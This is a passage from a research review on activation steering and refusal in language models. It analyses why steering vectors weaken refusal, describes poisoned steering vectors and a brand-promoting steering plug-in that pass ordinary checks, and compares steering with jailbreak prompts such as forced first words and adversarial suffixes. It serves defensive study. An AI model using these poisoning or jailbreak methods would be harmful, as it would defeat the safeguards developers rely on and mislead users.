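A correlation can't show that the overlap itself causes the damage, so Li and colleagues projected r out of each vector before adding it to the model. The vectors still kept most of their effect on refusal, which means overlap isn't the whole cause. The average size of the change in success rate, across all behaviours and coefficients, fell by 11% in Qwen2.5-3B, 15% in Gemma, 19% to 20% in the three larger Qwen models and 25% in Llama 2. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen under prefix injection, for example, it fell from 20.6 points to 17.4.

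Some of the remaining effect was probably noise. With 100 requests, one changed reply moves the success rate by a point, and the average change for Llama 2 on plain requests was only 1.5 points to begin with. But noise can't explain a remaining effect of 17 points.

Overlap accounts for nearly 90% of the variation between vectors, but removing it eliminates only a fifth of the effect. These results are compatible. For example, if refusal depended equally on four directions, and any vector that opposed one of them opposed the other three by the same amount, the cosine with the first direction would predict the damage perfectly. Projecting out that direction would still remove only a quarter of the damage.

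Li and Kasneci repeated the projection test on three models, using plain requests and six kinds of attack prompt. They also searched for a different direction whose removal would restore refusal while keeping the vector's intended effect. The table gives average attack success rates.

| Model | No steering | Steering | Refusal direction projected out of the vector | Learned direction projected out |
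|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Projecting out the refusal direction undid 13%, 45% and 15% of the increase in the three models. Removing the learned direction undid nearly all of the increase in Llama and more than all of it in the Qwen models. Li and Kasneci conclude that the damage comes from a separable component of the steering vector that lies mostly outside the standard refusal direction.

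I think this conclusion is too strong, because removing a direction from a vector can also add refusal to it. Suppose v is exactly at right angles to r, so it has no refusal component to remove. Let v̂ be v scaled to length one, and suppose the search finds the direction q = 0.3v̂ − 0.954r. Projecting q out of v gives

v − (q·v)q = 0.91v + 0.286‖v‖r

The new vector keeps 91% of the original and adds a push towards refusal that is 29% as long as v. The search could find such directions, although a limit on refusals of harmless requests constrained it. The two Qwen models ended up safer than without steering, which suggests that the learned direction worked at least partly by adding refusal. Its success therefore doesn't show that the original vector did its damage through one component.

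Projecting out r works much better on vectors made to suppress refusal. Aidakhmetov and colleagues found that the projection undid an average of 82% of the extra harmful compliance from their poisoned vectors. Those vectors had average cosines with r of 0.22 to 0.59, while their clean vectors had absolute cosines of at most 0.10. So the overlap hypothesis seems largely right for vectors that overlap heavily with r.

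### Harmful features with almost no overlap

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether overlap with the refusal direction explains the damage done by their sparse autoencoder features, and concluded that it does not. They took the 30 features that had led Llama 3.1-8B to answer the most harmful requests and measured each one's cosine with the refusal direction. The average was 0.027. The most harmful feature, which led the model to answer 35 requests, had a cosine of 0.005, and the seven they list individually range from −0.022 to 0.024.

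The seven listed features overlap with the refusal direction about as much as random directions would. In d dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one has a standard deviation of 1/√d, because the squared entries of a unit vector add up to 1 and so average 1/d. Activations in Llama 3.1-8B have 4,096 dimensions, so the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016. The average overlap for all 30 features is somewhat higher than chance would give, but still tiny.

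A tiny overlap with the refusal direction could still matter if the steering were strong enough. Korznikov and colleagues used a steering vector 0.75 times as long as the average activation. It therefore shifts the activation along the refusal direction by 0.75 times the cosine between the two directions, measured in average activation lengths.

| Vector | Cosine with r (size) | Shift in the refusal component, as a share of the activation's length |
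|---|---|---|
| Worst feature | 0.005 | 0.4% |
| Typical random direction | 0.016 | 1.2% |
| Average of the 30 worst features | 0.027 | 2.0% |
| A vector chosen to oppose refusal (invented example) | 0.4 | 30% |

The effect of a 1.2% shift depends on how far apart harmful and harmless requests lie along r. If the gap were, hypothetically, 20% of the activation's length, a typical random push would cover only 6% of it. Half of all random directions would also push towards refusal rather than away from it. Overlap with r is therefore a very unlikely explanation for a feature that broke refusal on 35 requests.

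The size of the push may matter more. The attention and MLP parts of each layer read a copy of the residual stream that the model has rescaled to a standard length, a step the equations in the first section left out. Adding a push at right angles to the activation, and 0.75 times as long, makes the activation √(1 + 0.75²) = 1.25 times as long. Rescaling then shrinks the original components by a fifth, including the refusal component. In the toy model, a request with a refusal score of 5.6 would fall to 4.5 and still get a refusal, but one with a score of 4.9 would fall to 3.9 and get an answer.

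This dilution requires no overlap with r, and adding a vector dilutes the activation as much as subtracting it does. Dilution can't be the whole explanation either, because nearly every random direction dilutes the activation by the same amount. Korznikov and colleagues found that 183 of their 1,000 features broke no requests while the worst broke 35, so the particular direction must also matter.

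### Do the two studies conflict?

The two studies may both be right, because they tested different vectors. The behaviour vectors varied widely in how much they overlapped with refusal, so overlap could explain why some did more damage than others. The most damaging sparse autoencoder features all had cosines near zero with the refusal direction, so overlap could explain little of their damage. The steering strengths also differed, and the two scales can't be converted because Li and colleagues multiplied the raw difference of averages and don't report how long their vectors were relative to the activations.

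Another difference is that Korznikov and colleagues used only direct requests, while the largest effects in the other study came from prompt attacks. That can't fully reconcile the results, since overlap also predicted the effects on direct requests, with an R² of 0.61 to 0.92. But those effects were small. Both groups tested Qwen2.5-7B on the same 100 requests. The behaviour vectors changed the success rate of direct requests by an average of 2.9 points, while random directions raised it from zero to 3.8%. Overlap may cause large damage only when a prompt attack has already brought the model close to complying.

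### More than one refusal direction

Li and colleagues suggest that projection failed to repair most of the damage because r is only one of several directions that control refusal. There is good independent evidence that more than one such direction exists.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradients to find refusal directions instead of averaging activations. A direction qualified if adding it caused refusals, removing it stopped them, and removing it hardly changed the answers to harmless requests. They also looked for whole regions of such directions. Each region was a cone, meaning every combination

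λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least zero

of N directions at right angles to one another. They found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. The least effective directions in a cone became much weaker as the number of dimensions grew, so five seems to be near the limit of what the method could find.

Directions at right angles can still influence each other in later layers, so the cones alone don't prove that refusal has several separate mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions where removing one doesn't change how strongly the others appear in the activations at any layer, and they found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together steadily raised the attack success rate, and removing four or more worked better than removing the standard refusal direction. Removing several standard directions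 taken from different layers did not produce this gain.

*SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) also reports that removing several directions at once raised the attack success rate in Qwen2-7B from 78% to 96%.

The choice of requests also affects which direction researchers find. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. These typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and some pairs were close to right angles. Adding any one of ten of these directions made all three test models refuse at least 85% of both harmful and harmless requests. Adding the direction for incomplete requests did this only in Gemma and had almost no effect in Qwen. Removing directions gave much more varied results. Removing a direction built from a mixture of all 11 kinds stopped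 70% to 87% of refusals in a common test set, while removing one built from a single kind stopped fewer than 40% in 30 of 33 cases. A steering vector could therefore still contain a lot of refusal-related content after researchers project out a refusal direction computed from one set of harmful requests.

This could explain why the repair was incomplete for the behaviour vectors, which might well oppose several refusal directions at once, but it explains much less about the random vectors. A random unit vector in 4,096 dimensions typically has a component of length √(5/4096), or about 0.035, within any five chosen dimensions. At the steering strength Korznikov and colleagues used, that component is 2.6% of the activation's length, divided among all five directions. Unless refusal depends on far more than five directions, or is extremely sensitive to some of them, random steering must also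 work in another way.

### What later layers do with the vector

Li and colleagues' other explanation is that later layers rebuild what the projection removed. A cleaned vector has no component along r when it enters the model, but the attention and MLP layers then process it with the rest of the hidden state, and their updates may point against r.

Wollschläger and colleagues observed something very similar when they found a refusal direction at right angles to the standard one and removed it from the activations. In later layers, the activations then also extended less along the standard direction. Removing the standard direction likewise made them extend less along the other one.

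Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, traced this kind of influence in a copy of Llama 3.1-8B that they had fine-tuned to refuse jailbreaks. They compared activations before and after fine-tuning and split the change into orthogonal directions. One dominant direction predicted whether the model would refuse, while smaller ones responded to features of the prompt such as role-play or a hypothetical setting. Suppressing most of the smaller directions shifted the activations along the dominant direction, even though the researchers had left that direction alone, and the model refused less.

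One of the smaller directions responded to prompts that combined an imagined scenario with a ready-made, agreeable opening. After it was removed, the model could no longer refuse prompts from PAIR, which uses this pattern, but could still refuse other attacks. A steering vector that disturbed such a direction would do little damage on plain requests but a lot under one attack. This would fit the larger effects Li and colleagues found with prompt attacks. However, Pan and colleagues had trained their model on these jailbreaks, so an ordinary chat model may not have such specialised directions.

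Later layers can also counteract an attack. Xu and colleagues found that the effect of steering one layer tended to fade in later layers. Joad and colleagues cite work on "hydra" features, which help produce refusals but stay inactive until earlier refusal features are suppressed. A vector's cosine with r at the layer where it is added doesn't show whether later layers will strengthen or cancel its effect on refusal.

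### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could settle much of this by controlling the overlap instead of taking whatever overlap a behaviour vector happens to have. They could build each test vector as

v = c r + √(1 − c²) u

where u is a random unit vector at right angles to r. Every such vector has length one, and its cosine with r is exactly c. The researchers would try several values of c with hundreds of different u, in one model and at one strength, on the same requests with and without a prompt attack. They would also replace each u with −u.

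If overlap with r is the whole cause, harmful compliance should depend only on c, and vectors with c = 0 should have no effect on it. If dilution is the cause, vectors with c = 0 should weaken refusal about equally for every u, including when u is reversed. If other refusal directions are responsible, some choices of u should weaken refusal and their opposites should strengthen it. Projecting those other directions out of u should remove most of the effect.

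A further step would test whether later layers rebuild the overlap. The researchers would record the refusal component s at each later layer without steering. They would then add a vector with c = 0 and reset the component at each of those layers:

h′ = h − (r·h)r + s r

If the model refuses again, the vector was weakening refusal through r, but only after later layers had processed it. If the model still complies, the vector weakens refusal in some other way. The comparison is cleanest at the first token of the reply, because the steered and unsteered models have read the same text up to that point.

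Korznikov and colleagues' 1,000 random directions would be a good place to start. Researchers could check whether the most damaging ones have a negative component along r, and whether they still break refusal when reversed, without building new vectors.

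## Can a shared steering vector carry a hidden attack?

The vectors in the last two sections weakened refusal by accident, but a supplier could also build one to weaken it deliberately. In June 2026, Aidakhmetov and colleagues showed that such a vector can work as advertised and pass several sensible checks while still making a model answer harmful requests. They tested it on only two small models, and one fairly simple repair undid most of the damage.

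### What the supplier publishes

The supplier's bundle contains 20 pairs of example texts, a steering vector, a recommended coefficient and a certificate. Both texts in a pair make the same ordinary request, such as to explain how a refrigerator works, but one ends with an extra instruction, for example to answer in lower-case letters. The vector is the usual difference between the model's average activations on the texts with the instruction and those without it, so adding it should make the model write in lower case without being told to.

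In a poisoned bundle, the attacker has changed a few words in the requests but not the extra instruction. Most changes look like harmless synonyms, such as "describe" for "write" or "concise" for "short". Each one slightly shifts the model's activation for that text, and together they produce a vector that steers the model away from refusing.

Suppose the new wording moves a text's activation by Δ along the refusal direction. The refusal component of the vector then changes by

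(average Δ of the texts with the instruction) − (average Δ of the texts without it)

Coordinated rewording can change the vector much more than careless rewording, which would mostly cancel out in these averages. Suppose there are 20 texts with the instruction and 20 without, and each moves by 0.3, at random towards or away from refusal. The vector then typically changes by about 0.3 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or 0.09. If all the texts with the instruction move away from refusal and all the others move towards it, the vector changes by 0.6. Each text still moves by only 0.3, so the individual texts are no stranger than in the random case.

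### How well the attack works

Aidakhmetov and colleagues built vectors for four attributes in both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1-8B: answering in Spanish, answering in French, writing in lower case and using bold text. They poisoned each of the eight combinations of model and attribute three times and averaged the results. They tested on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Three language models judged the answers to the harmful requests by majority vote, counting incoherent text as safe. All three agreed on 96% of the answers.

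The attack success rate was between 20% and 55% with the poisoned vectors, 19 to 51 percentage points higher than with clean vectors at the same coefficient. With clean vectors, the rate stayed below 11% in seven of the eight combinations. The exception was Gemma's lower-case vector, which had a success rate of 25% when clean and 49% when poisoned.

In seven combinations, the poisoned vector was about as long as the clean one, so stronger steering doesn't explain the result. However, the researchers chose the coefficients as an attacker would, to get as many harmful answers as possible while the vector still seemed to work. A user who chose a smaller coefficient than recommended might get fewer harmful answers.

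The main tests applied the vector only while the model read the request. For two of the poisoned vectors, the researchers also tried a version that kept steering throughout the reply, which requires a smaller coefficient. The success rate was 43% instead of 2% for Gemma's Spanish vector, and 40% instead of 6% for Llama's lower-case vector.

### Why a careful user might miss it

The supplier did compute the vector from the texts, so a user who recomputes it will get exactly the vector in the bundle. The certificate proves only that the vector came from those texts. Software security has a similar gap. SLSA's *Source integrity threats* places malicious changes that look benign outside the scope of SLSA, a standard for protecting software against tampering on its way from author to user.

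Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited eight open-source steering tools in *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, including repeng, vLLM Lens and llama.cpp's control vectors. None of them checks a digital signature or a checksum. Four can run arbitrary code when they load a vector file, so an attacker could hide ordinary malware in the file instead of targeting the model's refusals. Signatures would stop a stranger from swapping in a malicious vector, but they wouldn't help against a supplier who poisoned the texts used to build the vector before signing it.

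Reading the texts is unlikely to help much either. A poisoned bundle has about 120 changed words across its 40 texts, at most five in each, and the user has no original to compare them with. A few changes are clumsy, such as "receipt" for "recipe" or "photosynthetic" for "photosynthesis", but they look like sloppy editing. Aidakhmetov and colleagues describe the altered texts as plausible paraphrases, but they didn't test this on human readers.

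Testing the poisoned vector on harmless requests could make a user trust it more. In six combinations, it produced the advertised attribute about as often as the clean vector, within 7 percentage points. In the other two, it did so more often, by 11 points for Gemma's Spanish vector and 8 for Llama's lower-case vector. This check would have stopped the attack in only one of the eight combinations, Gemma's lower-case vector, because even the clean version worked on just 14% of requests.

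Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged only 17 of the 960 poisoned texts when used to screen them, but it flagged no clean texts, so a single flag would be a good reason to reject a whole bundle. The poisoned texts came from 24 bundles, and 11 of the 17 flagged texts were versions of one request, to explain a refrigerator to a ten-year-old. If that request appears only once in each half of a bundle, the flags affect at least six bundles, and a user who rejected any bundle with a flag would have rejected at least a quarter of the poisoned ones. That is still a poor detection rate, and an attacker could run the same screen before publishing and replace any flagged texts.

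Fine-tuning data has the same weakness. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested six defences that filter this data, some with full knowledge of the attack's mechanism and target, and concluded that poisoning can survive such filtering.

### Would a more robust average help?

A user could compute the vector in a way that tolerates some bad texts, instead of looking for them. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, using three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters and six behaviours, including power seeking and survival instinct. They replaced some of the example pairs with random text, swapped the labels on others, or inserted pairs that showed a different behaviour.

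Steering still mostly worked when up to 10–20% of the pairs were corrupted in any of the three ways. Above that level, pairs for a different behaviour could add that behaviour to the vector. The intended behaviour often changed little, so a user might not notice the addition.

Anderson and colleagues then replaced the ordinary average with a robust one, which gives less weight to examples far from the centre of the data. This removed most of the damage in most cases. The robust average was unreliable when the inserted behaviour resembled the intended one, because it sometimes gave less weight to the good examples instead.

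A robust average would probably do less against Aidakhmetov and colleagues' attack, though neither group tested this. With about 120 changes and at most five per text, the attacker must have altered at least 24 of the 40 texts, far more than 20% of the data, but each text has moved only a little. If most of the examples have shifted in a coordinated way, there may be no obvious outliers to discount.

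### Measuring the overlap with refusal

The simplest check that works is to send the model harmful requests with the vector switched on. Even at the lowest success rate, 20%, a test with 20 requests would miss the problem only about 1% of the time. A few harmful answers wouldn't prove anyone had poisoned the vector, since some clean vectors also produced them, but the user would have good reason not to deploy it either way.

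A user can also measure the vector's cosine with the reverse of the refusal direction, since anyone who can add a vector to a model can usually record the model's activations. As the previous section noted, this cosine was at most 0.10 in absolute value for the clean vectors and averaged 0.22 to 0.59 for the poisoned ones.

If the overlap is suspiciously large, the user can project the refusal direction out of the vector. On average, this undid 82% of the increase in attack success, and in three combinations the repaired vector was at least as safe as the clean one. The advertised attribute appeared about as often as before, with no change larger than 9 percentage points. Projection also had almost no effect on the clean vectors in the seven combinations that worked properly, so a user could apply it to every download without checking the overlap first.

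Some results were weaker than the 82% average. Projection lowered the success rate by 51 points in the best case but by only 9 in the worst. Since poisoning had raised every combination's rate by at least 19 points, at least about half of the increase remained in the worst case. Projection also removed much less of the effect that ordinary behaviour vectors had on refusal, as the previous section described.

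An attacker who expects this check could try to keep the overlap small. Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested this strategy on Llama's lower-case vector, which had shown the largest increase.

| Llama 3.1-8B, lower-case vector | Overlap against refusal | Attack success rate | Harmless requests answered in lower case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.007 | 4.3% | 83% |
| Poisoned, no limit | 0.48 | 55% | 91% |
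| Poisoned, overlap limited to 0.10 | at most 0.10 | 5.7% | 87% |

With the limit at 0.10, the attack kept only 3% of its advantage over the clean vector. It kept no more than 9% at any of the five limits tested, from 0.05 to 0.30. This is strong evidence that the check works, but it covers only one combination.

The results also suggest that no single threshold is safe in every case. With the loosest limit, the overlap in this combination reached 0.21 and the success rate was 8.3%, about 4 points above the clean vector. In another combination, the average overlap was 0.22 and the success rate rose by at least 19 points. The coefficients may explain part of the difference, since the lower-case vector had the smallest coefficient in the main tests. A user should therefore check the vector's length and coefficient as well as its cosine.

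### Attacks that leave refusal alone

Checking a steering vector for overlap with refusal won't find an attack that targets a different behavior. Yan and colleagues built a steering plug-in that promotes a chosen brand when users ask for shopping advice. The plug-in is more elaborate than a single fixed vector, because it steers harmful requests and shopping questions differently.

The plug-in strengthens refusal, as advertised. In Llama 3.1-8B, it raised the refusal rate on a set of safety questions from 84% to 98%. The version built for Coca-Cola also made the model mention the brand in response to 98% of neutral consumer questions, up from 27%. Across five models and six brands, this share ranged from 4% to 60% without the plug-in and from 62% to 100% with it.

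A user who tested this plug-in on harmful requests would see good results. To notice the problem, they would have to ask ordinary shopping questions and compare the answers with the unsteered model's. More generally, anyone checking a third-party vector has to guess what the supplier might want to change, which could be many things besides refusal.

### Has anyone done this outside a laboratory?

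There is no known case of a poisoned steering vector in real use. Attackers do upload harmful files to model-sharing sites, but the known cases are more conventional. In May 2026, a fake copy of an OpenAI model reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 reported downloads, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026). Someone may have inflated that number. The files installed a program that stole data from browsers and cryptocurrency wallets.

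*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face in November. The scan found five malicious models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. The attackers had hidden a Windows program in the model file or added secret instructions to the template that formats each conversation. The detection tool published with the scan checks for those two methods. A poisoned steering vector needs neither, so the scan is only weak evidence that no such vectors exist.

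It isn't obvious what an attacker would gain by secretly removing refusal from somebody else's model, since people who want a model without safeguards can easily find one. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) counts more than 6,500 models on the site in July with tags such as "uncensored". The likely victims are developers who want their product to refuse harmful requests and would be responsible for what it told their customers. A supplier could profit more clearly from a vector that promotes a brand, because an advertiser might pay for it.

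Aidakhmetov and colleagues' results may not carry over to larger models, since they tested no model above 8 billion parameters. They also didn't test whether a vector poisoned for one model would work on another. Preparing the texts requires access to the model's internals, so an attacker can't target a closed model unless its weights leak or its owner grants that access.

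## Does success inside the model show that a prompt could do the same?

Most people who use a language model can only send it text. When a steering vector makes a safety-trained model answer harmful requests, this shows that the model is also unsafe for these users only if the steered answers are really harmful, some prompt can cause the same change in the model, and a person with prompt-only access can find that prompt.

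There is good evidence that steering produces harmful answers, although lenient judges overstate how many. Whether a prompt could do the same is much less certain. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, no prompt puts a model in exactly the same internal state as steering does. The paper warns against treating successful steering as evidence that a prompt would work. The warning is sound, but the theorem gives it limited support, because a prompt could get a harmful answer without exactly reproducing a steered state.

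### Why no prompt reproduces a steered state exactly

The vocabulary is fixed and the context window limits a prompt's length, so the number of possible prompts is finite, though enormous. Each prompt produces one activation at each token and layer, so the activations that prompts can produce are isolated points. Steering moves an activation away from one of these points. A prompt could produce the steered activation only if the move ended exactly on another point.

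Mishra and colleagues turn this picture into a proof by extending an earlier theorem. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at their last tokens, meaning with probability one when training starts from random weights. Their proof treats the squared distance between the two activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strict form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. It isn't zero everywhere, because at least one choice of weights gives the two prompts different activations. Random weights therefore have zero probability of falling in the no-volume set, and a finite number of gradient-descent steps won't move them into it.

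For steering, the squared distance becomes

g = ‖a′ − (a + v)‖²

where a′ is the activation from a candidate prompt, a is the activation from the original prompt just before the latest push, and v is the steering vector. The candidate reproduces the steered activation only if g is zero. Mishra and colleagues prove that this almost surely never happens when v is random. They prove the same for a difference of averages, the usual recipe for a steering vector, if each average covers at least two texts. An adversary could still hit one particular activation by setting v to a′ − a. But the steered and natural activations would then almost surely differ at the next token, so the match wouldn't last.

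The proof for differences of averages also assumes that the example texts vary in length and that no position holds the same token in every text of a set. Mishra and colleagues write that all practical sets meet these conditions, but sets of chat prompts don't, because chat templates begin and end every request with identical tokens. Arditi and colleagues computed the refusal direction at those closing tokens. The gap is probably repairable, because the proof needs only one example network in which g isn't zero. If the original and candidate prompts end in different tokens, a network that passes each token's embedding through unchanged is such an example. When all the example texts end in the same token, their averages in this network are equal, so v is zero and the two prompts' activations still differ.

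The theorems also treat activations as exact real numbers, while computers store them with limited precision. The difference seems to matter little in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues compared billions of pairs of prompts across six models and found no two with the same activation. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no matching activations in Llama 3 and Qwen models even after rounding to 8 bits, and a modest number after rounding to 4 bits.

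### Searching for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts in three small models: Llama 3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Gemma 3 1B. They steered each model away from refusal on ten harmful requests, and towards an "evil" persona on ten open-ended questions. They then tried to recover a prompt from the activations, using an algorithm from Nikolaou and colleagues. The algorithm tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next position.

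The algorithm recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations. With steered activations, it failed at the first token every time because no token gave a close match. When the researchers took the nearest token at each position, they usually recovered the original prompt, and the unsteered model responded to it normally.

This is a narrow search. It considers only prompts of the same length as the original, and it requires a match at every position, while a user would only want an answer. It is also less surprising than it looks that the original token stays nearest. If another token's activation is b, its squared distance from the steered activation is

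‖a + v − b‖² = ‖v‖² + ‖a − b‖² + 2v·(a − b)

and the original's is just ‖v‖². If v is nearly at right angles to the differences between tokens, the original stays nearest however long v is. The experiment may therefore show only that swapping one token for another moves the activation in different directions from steering.

In a second experiment, Mishra and colleagues tested longer, many-example prompts. These put up to 64 harmful requests with compliant answers before the real request, so that the model continues the pattern. They then compared the model's activations on the same request and answer with steering alone and with the examples alone.

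In Llama, the longer prompts got the model to stop refusing, but they moved its activations further from the steered ones. The distance was smallest when the prompt had no examples. In the other two models, the distance rose only slightly as the prompts got longer. No prompt came close to matching the steered activations in any of the three models. Mishra and colleagues conclude that prompting and steering work by different mechanisms.

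Total distance is a poor test of that conclusion. As an invented example, suppose steering moves the activation for a prompt without examples 5 units against the refusal direction. Suppose that adding many examples to the prompt, without steering, also moves the activation 5 units against refusal, but moves it 12 units in unrelated directions as well because the model is processing a long list. The many-example activation is then 12 units from the steered one, compared with 5 units for the original activation, even though it has the same refusal component as the steered one. Measuring the distance along the refusal direction separately would show whether something like this happened.

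In preliminary tests, Mishra and colleagues also tried an automated prompt optimiser and "soft tokens", which are learned lists of numbers that take the place of real tokens. Neither reproduced the steered answers. Llama could copy a steered answer word for word when the prompt contained it, but its activations still didn't match the steered ones. This result supports the theorem, but it also shows that the theorem can't settle questions about behaviour, because different activations can produce the same output.

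### Forcing the first word

The paper's most useful experiment compares steering with a very simple attack, in which the attacker writes the first word of the model's reply and the model continues from there. The attacker chooses a word that often opens a helpful answer. Mishra and colleagues tried both attacks on 572 harmful requests. One of the seven models had received latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to behave safely while its activations are being perturbed. The table gives attack success rates.

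| Model | No attack | Forced first word | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 55.9% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 49.8% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 16.1% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 39.7% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

In five of the six ordinary models, forcing one word worked about as well as steering or came within seven percentage points of it. This fits the evidence that refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of a reply. The specially trained model resisted the forced word completely, but steering still stopped most of its refusals. For this model, the success of steering did not mean that the simpler attack would work.

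These figures come from a rule that counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. The rule is too loose here, since it counts more than half of Qwen's replies as successes even with no attack. It also counts garbled text, so the 91% could include many replies that were useless to an attacker. The specially trained model used a refusal phrase in every reply in the other two conditions, so steering did change its behaviour, but the table doesn't show how often that change produced real help with a harmful request.

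The 0% figure also covers only one crude attack on one model, and a more elaborate prompt might have succeeded. The forced word requires an interface that lets the attacker start the model's reply, so it isn't quite a prompt-only attack. Some developer services allow this, but an ordinary chat window doesn't. The high success rates in the other models therefore don't prove that someone typing into a chat window could do the same.

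### The same answer from a different state

The theorem for random vectors holds no matter how short the vector is. Even a vector too short to change a single word of the reply would put the model in a state that no prompt reproduces exactly. Being in such a state therefore can't explain why a steered model complies.

According to the theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues, "How do I bake bread?" and "How can I bake bread?" never produce identical activations. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the result to the model's output probabilities, which would also differ at least slightly. The model can still give both questions the same answer. For safety, it matters whether a prompt can disable refusal, either by bringing the model close enough to a steered state or in some other way. Mishra and colleagues leave close matches to future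 work and accept that some jailbreak prompts may succeed without resembling steering.

Even two steering vectors for the same behaviour can differ. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that vectors built from seven styles of prompt pointed in different directions but had similar average effects.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, asked the reverse question, whether steering can imitate a prompt. Each attention layer has several units called heads, each of which outputs a weighted average of information from many tokens. Zhu and Zhu proved that, under certain conditions, changing one existing token's activation gives a head exactly the same output as adding a token to the prompt. This is possible because different sets of activations can give the same average, and so have the same effect on a later step. The proof doesn't make steering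 and prompting equivalent in a whole model, because it covers one head in one layer with everything else held fixed, and the required vector depends on the particular text.

Prompts and steering also differ in where they act. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how instructions, such as one to be sycophantic, change a model's activations at each token of its reply. The instructions had a strong effect on some tokens and almost none on others, while ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token. They then trained a steering method to imitate prompts by varying its strength from token to token, and it outperformed existing steering methods on three benchmarks. So even if ordinary steering and a prompt pushed in the same direction, they would produce different activations at many tokens.

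Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, provide the best evidence that the two methods can substitute for each other. They gave Llama 3.1-8B a series of yes-or-no answers from someone with a particular character, such as a narcissist, while also steering the model towards or away from that character. One equation predicted the probability p that the model's next answer would be in character:

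log[p / (1 − p)] = b + kα + cN^q

Here α is the steering coefficient, N is the number of examples, and b, k, c and q are fitted to the data. The predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual behaviour.

In the equation, more steering can make up for fewer examples, and vice versa. Suppose, for illustration, that b = −4, k = 1, c = 1 and q = 0.5. Without steering, the model reaches a 50% chance of answering in character after 16 examples, because −4 + √16 = 0. With a steering coefficient of 2, it reaches 50% after 4 examples.

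If refusal followed this equation, a long enough prompt could also produce any behaviour that steering could. But Bigelow and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected both methods to work, so their results can't show how often success with one predicts success with the other. They also measured yes-or-no answers rather than harmful instructions. Mishra and colleagues object that the two methods put the model in different internal states. This is true, but it doesn't contradict the equation, which predicts the model's answers rather than its activations.

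### Suffixes that suppress the refusal direction

Some prompts interfere with the same direction that steering attacks use. Arditi and colleagues studied an adversarial suffix, a string of apparently meaningless text that makes a model comply when someone adds it to a harmful request. They took 128 harmful requests that Qwen 1.8B normally refused and gave the model each one as written, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length.

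For each version, they measured the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the refusal direction. The similarity was high for the plain requests and stayed high when a random string was added. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless requests.

The researchers traced part of this drop to the eight attention heads that normally contribute most to the refusal direction. These heads usually attend to the harmful request, but when the suffix was added, they attended more to it and contributed much less to the refusal direction. The suffix therefore had a similar effect to projecting out the refusal direction, but it worked by shifting attention rather than editing activations.

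Arditi and colleagues tested only one suffix on one model. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) provide broader evidence in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four models (Qwen2.5-3B, Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2-1B) and tested each suffix on harmful requests other than the one it was made for, which gave 990,000 results per model.

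In all four models, suffixes that pushed activations further against the refusal direction were more likely to work. A one-standard-deviation increase in this push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 in Llama 3.2 and by 21 to 37 in the other models, with the other measures at their averages. Movement at right angles to the refusal direction had weaker effects, raising the odds in two models and lowering them in the other two. These are correlations, but together with the steering experiments they make it likely that suffixes work largely by suppressing the refusal direction.

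The theorem offers little reassurance. Although no suffix reproduces a steered activation exactly, suffixes can weaken the same internal signal and get the same kind of answer.

An ordinary user may not be able to find such a suffix, because Ball and colleagues generated theirs with GCG, which uses the model's gradients and so needs internal access. An attacker could run the search on an open-weight model and try the results on a closed one. In their tests, suffixes made for Llama 3.2 often worked on Qwen, but suffixes made for Qwen rarely worked on Llama 3.2. Arditi and colleagues consider it unclear how well such prompts transfer to closed models. Many-example prompts, however, can be written by anyone without internal access.

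### What each kind of test can show

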